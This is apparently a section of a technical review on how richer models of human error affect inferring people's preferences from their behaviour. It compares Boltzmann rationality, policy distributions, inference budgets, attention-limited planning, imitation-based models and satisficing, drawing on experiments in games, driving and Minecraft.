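A single β measures how reliable a person is, but not what kind of mistakes they make. Richer error models are meant to represent specific kinds of mistakes, such as acting out of habit, stopping a search too early, or failing to notice something. Researchers can test such a model by giving people a known goal and checking how well the model predicts what they do. In a test closer to preference inference, researchers withhold the goal from the inference method and check whether the method recovers it. They have done the prediction test far more often.

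### Letting β vary with the situation

The smallest change is to replace β with a function of the situation s:

P(a) ∝ exp(β(s) · Q(s, a)).

This can represent a driver who is alert in the morning and tired at night, or a chess player who gets careless when ahead. It still gives equally good options the same probability, so it can't explain why players avoid complicated winning moves. It also can't represent the novice in the two-move game, who chooses the worse move more often than the better one.

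*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) applies the idea to whole paths. A path's probability is proportional to the exponential of the sum of β(s) · r(s) over the states it visits, where β(s) is the person's rationality in state s and r(s) is the reward there. Because β(s) and r(s) appear only as a product, we can't separate them using one person's behaviour. For example, we can't tell whether someone drives on icy roads because they are careless there or because they don't mind ice.

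Lerner therefore assumes that several people share a reward function but are skilled in different situations. Comparing them can show that one person handles ice more reliably than another. But if everyone is careless on ice, the method may still lead us to conclude that ice doesn't matter to them.

In one small simulated grid, Lerner's method recovered the rewards and the values of β that generated the behaviour. Lerner also planned to test it on recordings of 88 people playing Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, but didn't complete those experiments.

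### Drawing a habit instead of a single action

In the Boltzmann model, yesterday's mistake says nothing about today's. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, change this by applying the exponential to whole policies instead of single actions:

p(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π)),

where J(π) is the expected total reward from following policy π. A person draws one policy and keeps to it, so the same mistake can recur.

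Suppose a commuter can take a short route or a longer one that scores two points worse. Each commuter habitually takes the longer route on either 95% or 5% of days. The table shows the predicted chance that the commuter takes the longer route tomorrow, with β = 1 and J measured per day.

| What the observer has seen | Boltzmann model over single trips | Boltzmann policy distribution |
|---|---|---|
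| Nothing yet | 12% | 18% |
| Longer route once | 12% | 73% |
| Longer route four days running | 12% | 95% |

Real tasks have too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to turn a random list of numbers into a policy, and rewarded it for producing policies that were successful and varied. A second network then learned to predict a person's next action from the actions so far.

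On recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, the Boltzmann model predicted players' moves no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. The policy distribution predicted them almost as well as a network trained to imitate other players, although it had seen no human play before each episode began and each episode lasted less than three minutes. When a player kept making the same poor move in the same situation, the policy distribution learned to predict it.

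Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial partners to cooperate with each model of a human. Partners trained with the policy distribution scored higher than those trained with the Boltzmann model in all three kitchens, though this test paired them with a network trained on human play rather than with real people.

The researchers knew the reward function in all these experiments. They expect better predictions to improve reward inference, but left that to future work. The two-move game suggests how inference might change. Suppose the observer treats any fixed probability of choosing A as a possible habit, and sets β = 1 for average points per game. However many games one novice plays, w = 0 never becomes more than about 5.5 times as probable as w = 1, because all those games are evidence about a single habit. Under the ordinary Boltzmann model, ten choices made w = 0 four billion times as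 probable as w = 1.

The policy distribution could prevent a lot of overconfidence, although a higher β would weaken this effect. It doesn't protect against mistakes that many people share, because each new novice counts as a separate draw. After ten novices make the same mistake, w = 0 would be more than 20 million times as probable as w = 1.

### Estimating how much a person computed

The novice's mistake comes from looking only one step ahead, and a model can represent that directly. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, assume that people run a sensible search and stop it early. The budget b is the number of steps before they stop:

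P(a) = Σ P(b) · P(a | reward function, budget b).

The method estimates the reward function together with how often each person, or group of people, uses each budget. It has to try every budget, but many search procedures can stop at any point and give an answer, so a single run to the largest budget also gives the answers for all the smaller ones.

In the two-move game, a player with a budget of one step sees A as worth +1, and a player with a budget of two sees it as worth 1 − 5w. The novice's choices fit a budget of one with any w, or a budget of two with w = 0. The expert's choices fit only a budget of two with w = 1. If both players want the same thing, w must be 1, however many novices there are. Fitting a separate β for each person doesn't guarantee this result, because a large enough majority of novices can outweigh the experts.

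This works because the model includes the novice's actual mistake. Jacob and colleagues first tested their version in similarly favourable conditions. Simulated people walked through mazes with five exits of unknown value, searching 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The observer knew how they searched and how they estimated the value of places beyond their search.

| Model | Next steps predicted correctly |
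|---|---|
| No search | 5% |
| Always searches 20 steps | 16% |
| Boltzmann model with fitted β | 20% |
| Inferred budget | 44% |

The method recovered the five budgets almost perfectly, while the β values fitted by the Boltzmann model hardly differed between people who searched one step and those who searched twenty. But Jacob and colleagues don't report how close the inferred exit values were to the true ones. They suggest the remaining prediction errors come entirely from mistakes in the inferred values, which would mean the method found people's budgets more accurately than their preferences.

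The gains were much smaller with real people. In a language game, a speaker had to describe one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out. Only a speaker who considers how the listener will interpret the words might think to call a purple patch "blue" because another patch is also purple. The budget was the number of steps of such reasoning. Across 46,994 recorded rounds, the budget model, with budgets inferred for players of different skill, identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a fitted β. When the researchers grouped rounds by difficulty instead, the budget model did slightly worse (82.7% against 83.5%).

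In chess, the budget was the number of positions a search examined before choosing a move. The search started from moves that were likely according to a network trained on human games. Inferring a budget for each rating group predicted 44.17% of moves, compared with 43.77% for the next best method, which fitted how far each group departs from the network's predictions. Using a fixed budget predicted 43.64%, and the network alone predicted 42.06%.

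The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game. In the language game, the weakest players seemed to describe colours literally, while stronger ones sometimes took the listener into account. These two results fit the evidence from four-in-a-row that planning depth grows with expertise. But the players' goals were already known in both cases, so neither result shows that inferring budgets helps to infer preferences more accurately.

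People also differ in how deeply they reason about what others will do. In *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) infer this depth for drivers. A level-0 driver is short-sighted. A level-1 driver expects everyone else to be at level 0, a level-2 driver expects level 1, and so on. Drivers at every level make Boltzmann choices given their expectations. The method updates the probability of each level after every action while it learns the rewards.

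Tian and colleagues found that, on real driving data, the resulting rewards explained drivers' behaviour better than rewards from a method that fixes in advance who leads and who follows. The drivers' actual preferences are unknown, so this too tests only how well the rewards predict behaviour.

### Foresight that changes from moment to moment

A person may look far ahead on an empty road and only a moment ahead when a car comes close. In the November 2026 study of road crossing and highway driving by Kim and colleagues, a planner of depth h adds up the next h rewards,

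r₀ + γ · r₁ + … + γ^(h−1) · r₍h−1₎,

and relies on a learned estimate for everything later. The person's predicted behaviour is a mixture of these planners, with weights that depend on the situation:

P(a | s) = Σ P(h | s) · P(a | s, depth h).

Changing the discount factor can't reproduce this cut-off, because discounting makes distant rewards smaller but never zero. The depths ranged from 2 to 10 steps in the crossing task and from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds on the highway.

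Kim and colleagues also tested simpler versions, which show where the improvement in accuracy came from.

| Model | Crossing: actions predicted | Highway: actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One limited depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within each attempt | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of depths that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation without a reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

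In the crossing task, most of the gain over standard IRL came from using a single limited depth. On the highway, letting the depth vary with the situation mattered more. A simple rule based on time until a collision predicted highway drivers' actions as well as imitation did, so predicting these actions doesn't require knowing much about what drivers want.

The predictions improved, but the inferred rewards stayed close to standard IRL's, so the extra structure may mainly explain how people pursue their goals. Kim and colleagues' results give this some support. They divided the crossing task into ten kinds of situation, based on the part of the road and how close the cars were. The inferred reward favoured stepping forward in all ten, even though participants waited more often than they stepped forward in six. The method therefore didn't always infer a preference for the more common action.

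Still, the agreement is weak evidence that the rewards are right, because both methods learned from the same actions and represented rewards in a similar way. Kim and colleagues also gave the planners the task's bonus or penalty at the end of each attempt during training, so the method didn't have to infer the whole goal. They see the inferred reward as describing one participant in one environment, and don't claim that it is the true reward or that it would carry over to another environment. Participants were playing for a known score, so researchers could use the same data to test the inferred rewards directly against it.

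The inferred depths should also be interpreted with caution. On the highway, the estimated change in a driver's depth near another car was only weakly reproducible across training runs (correlations of 0.17 to 0.28). A method can therefore predict actions better without measuring foresight reliably.

### Planning with part of the picture

Someone can plan well and still go wrong because they left something out. Banerjee and colleagues model a driver who attends to a set C of the objects on the road and plans as if nothing else were there. The driver is more likely to choose a set that leads to good plans and contains few objects:

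P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − number of objects in C + bias(C)).

V(C) measures how well the resulting plan works on the real road, including the objects the driver ignored. The bias term covers tendencies such as overlooking ice. The method explains a route by adding up the route's probability over all the sets of objects the driver might have attended to.

Standard IRL failed to reproduce the routes of the simulated driver who overlooked ice, but it could adjust only the rewards for driving on ice. A more flexible reward function might have come closer, so the failure doesn't show that no reward function could explain the routes. However, the driver decided what to attend to once per trip, so later actions depended on a choice that isn't visible on the road. A standard model that predicts each action from the car's current position can't represent that dependence.

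In a test on 1,000 simulated drivers with different biases, the method estimated biases about ice and traffic cones well, but those about parked cars less well. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers nearly always attended to one that mattered, whatever their bias, so the bias had little effect on their behaviour. In a more realistic simulator with ten recorded traffic scenes, 12 minutes of driving was enough to estimate three other biases. Both tests used simulated drivers and known rewards.

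*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) tested whether modelling what people notice helps to infer what they want. A simulated walker, Alice, prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. In some mazes she can reach the bakery only by cutting through unlocked buildings, but she doesn't realise they are unlocked. She goes to the bakery in one of three mazes and to the restaurant in the other two.

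Suppose a walker goes to the less preferred place 5% of the time when both seem reachable, and an observer starts with even odds on whether Alice prefers the bakery or the restaurant. If the observer assumes that she knows about the shortcuts, she must have made two mistakes if she prefers the bakery but only one if she prefers the restaurant, so the observer would be 95% sure that she prefers the restaurant. An observer who thinks there is a 50% chance that she hasn't noticed the shortcuts would instead be about 91% sure that she prefers the bakery.

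Rane and colleagues found the same reversal with their full model. When Alice didn't know about the shortcuts, standard IRL gave high confidence to the wrong preference, while the method that inferred her knowledge and preferences together got her preference right. When she did know about them, the two methods did about equally well. The researchers also showed the paths to 100 people, 70% of whom judged her preference correctly in the difficult case.

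This is direct evidence of better reward recovery, but from a very easy version of the problem. The observer chose between two preferences and two states of knowledge, and one combination was exactly right. On a real street, a person could fail to notice many more things than that, and Rane and colleagues say that a list written in advance, like theirs, wouldn't be enough.

### Copying human behaviour

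Researchers can train a network to learn people's mistakes from their behaviour instead of describing those mistakes themselves. To be useful for inferring goals, the network has to take the goal as an input, so that an observer can work out which goal makes a person's actions most likely. Maia can't do this because it learned only from people trying to win at chess, so it can't model a father who is trying to lose to his daughter.

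Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained networks that do take a goal as input. They recorded 18 sessions in which five people built houses from a plan in the building game Minecraft, sometimes with a human helper. They compared eight models of a builder, including the four below. The prediction error is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model assigned to people's actions when they built alone.

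| Model of the builder | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Planner close to the Boltzmann model | 12.23 | 99% |
| Near-optimal planner | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The planners worked much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. Imitation predicted them best, but small errors accumulated until it fell far behind real builders. A combination of the two did well on both measures. It searches for actions that help complete the house but favours those a person would be likely to take.

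The researchers used this combined model to train an assistant that can't see the plan. It watches the builder and predicts which block belongs in each place, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ houses possible. If it builds a wall too high and the person removes one block, it removes the other extra blocks. Real people needed fewer building actions with this assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated human helpers and 4.0 for an expert human.

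This is the strongest evidence here that a richer model of people can support goal inference outside a simulation. It doesn't show how much the error model contributed, because real people didn't try an assistant trained with the Boltzmann-like builder. In simulation, however, Laidlaw and colleagues found that builders combining imitation with planning generally produced the best assistants. The assistant also handled houses it hadn't seen in training, but all the goals were of one kind, with a point for each correct block. The network wasn't trained on builders who cared about finishing quickly or using cheap materials.

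Schwarzer and colleagues trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without an error model. They prove that, with enough training data, this approach does as well as any method could on behaviour like that in the training examples. It can even learn from gestures, which aren't attempts to achieve the goal.

### Taking the first option that seems good enough

In the chess endgames that Salant and Spenkuch studied, satisficing fit players' choices better than a model in which they choose the move that looks best. Yet satisficing has played little part in preference inference. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (2020) mentions it as a possible direction for future work on recovering goals from imperfect demonstrations.

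*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) does use the idea, but to imitate people, not to infer their rewards. It assumes that a demonstration was acceptable to the person who gave it, by a standard that can change with experience, tiredness or the weather. The paper points out that matching someone's average reward, as IRL aims to do, guarantees an acceptable result only on average, so an imitator could do very well on some occasions and unacceptably badly on others.

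It is still possible to work out what satisficing would mean for an observer. Suppose a person considers two options in random order, following the satisficing rule from the chess study. If the options seem good enough with probabilities q_a and q_b, then

P(a) = ½ · (1 + q_a − q_b).

If both options almost always pass, the person chooses each about half the time, even if one is far better. A Boltzmann observer would conclude that the person is indifferent. An observer who knew about the satisficing would learn only that the options are about equally likely to pass, and would need other evidence to rank them.

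Complexity also makes preferences harder to infer, because a good option passes less often if it is harder to judge, just as an option does if it is worse. In the earlier example, a simple drawing move seemed good enough 98% of the time and a complicated winning move 58% of the time. If the errors in the player's estimates follow a bell curve, an observer who knew both percentages would rank the win higher only by assuming that the spread of errors is at least ten times as large for the win as for the draw.

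Chess tablebases provide a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on what players choose, but few other activities have anything similar. Without such a measure, a satisficing model could explain almost any unpopular option as either bad or complicated. So although satisficing describes some human mistakes well, nobody has yet turned it into a practical way of inferring preferences.

### Why better prediction may not mean better rewards

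Laidlaw and Dragan argue that a model that can't explain people's behaviour when their reward is known can't be relied on to infer the reward from their behaviour. This is a good reason to reject a model that predicts badly, but the model that predicts best may not infer the best rewards. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, the method that predicted simulated people best recovered almost nothing of what they wanted.

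Part of the reason is that copying someone takes less information than understanding them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a result for rewards that are weighted sums of features, like those in the taxi study. A program that matches a driver's average number of left turns, motorway miles and so on earns the same reward as the driver, whatever the weights are. It can copy the driver without knowing whether the driver minds left turns more than slow streets. The weights matter when a new road offers a different trade-off.

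A richer error model can also make this worse, because each kind of mistake it allows is another way to explain an action without changing the reward. An observer who allows for short-sightedness correctly learns nothing about w from novices alone. The overconfident Boltzmann observer predicts the same choices equally well, so a test of predictive accuracy wouldn't favour the more cautious observer.

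Better error models can still help. Hong and colleagues found that inference improved as they made their error model more like real Lunar Lander players, though the observer had only one number to infer. No study of the seven models compares a richer model with the Boltzmann model at recovering a known reward from real people's actions. To test this, researchers could give people a known goal, hide it from both methods, and measure how well an assistant performs in a new situation using each inferred reward.

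For now, the best model depends on what the observer knows. Imitation combined with planning has the best support when there are recordings of people pursuing similar goals. The policy distribution is a good option for predicting someone's repeated mistakes from a few minutes of behaviour. When the observer has good reason to think people have overlooked something specific, such as a later loss or an unlocked door, a model of limited search or attention is the most promising way to infer what they want. The evidence for this last use comes from simulations in which the researchers supplied the right explanation in advance.

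The table compares the models on the properties that matter most in the evidence about human mistakes. "In principle" means that the model's structure allows the property, but these studies didn't test it.

| Model | Sensitive to complexity? | Can errors change in kind with skill? | Do errors persist? | Transfers to new goals? | Data needed | Evidence of better reward recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
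| β that varies with the situation | Between situations, not between options | No | No, only error rates do | In principle | Several people with the same goal | One small simulation that matched the model |
| Boltzmann policy distribution | No | Only towards less costly habits | Yes | In principle | A few minutes per person, plus a simulator | None |
| Inference budget | Yes | Yes | Yes, when the same problem recurs | In principle | Behaviour from people with different budgets | None reported; it recovered simulated budgets |
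| State-dependent foresight | Partly, through depth | Partly, through depth | Partly | Not claimed | About 85 to 146 attempts per person in the crossing task | None; rewards stayed similar to standard IRL's |
| Attention-limited planning | Partly, through the number of objects | Yes, if attention improves | Yes, within a trip | In principle | A list of things people might overlook | Yes, in simple simulated mazes |
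| Policies learned from human data | Yes, if the data show it | Yes, if the data cover different levels | Yes, if the network sees past actions | To goals like those in training | From 18 sessions to millions of moves | Indirect, from a helpful building assistant |
| Satisficing | Yes | In principle | Yes, when good options are complex | In principle | A separate measure of complexity | None |
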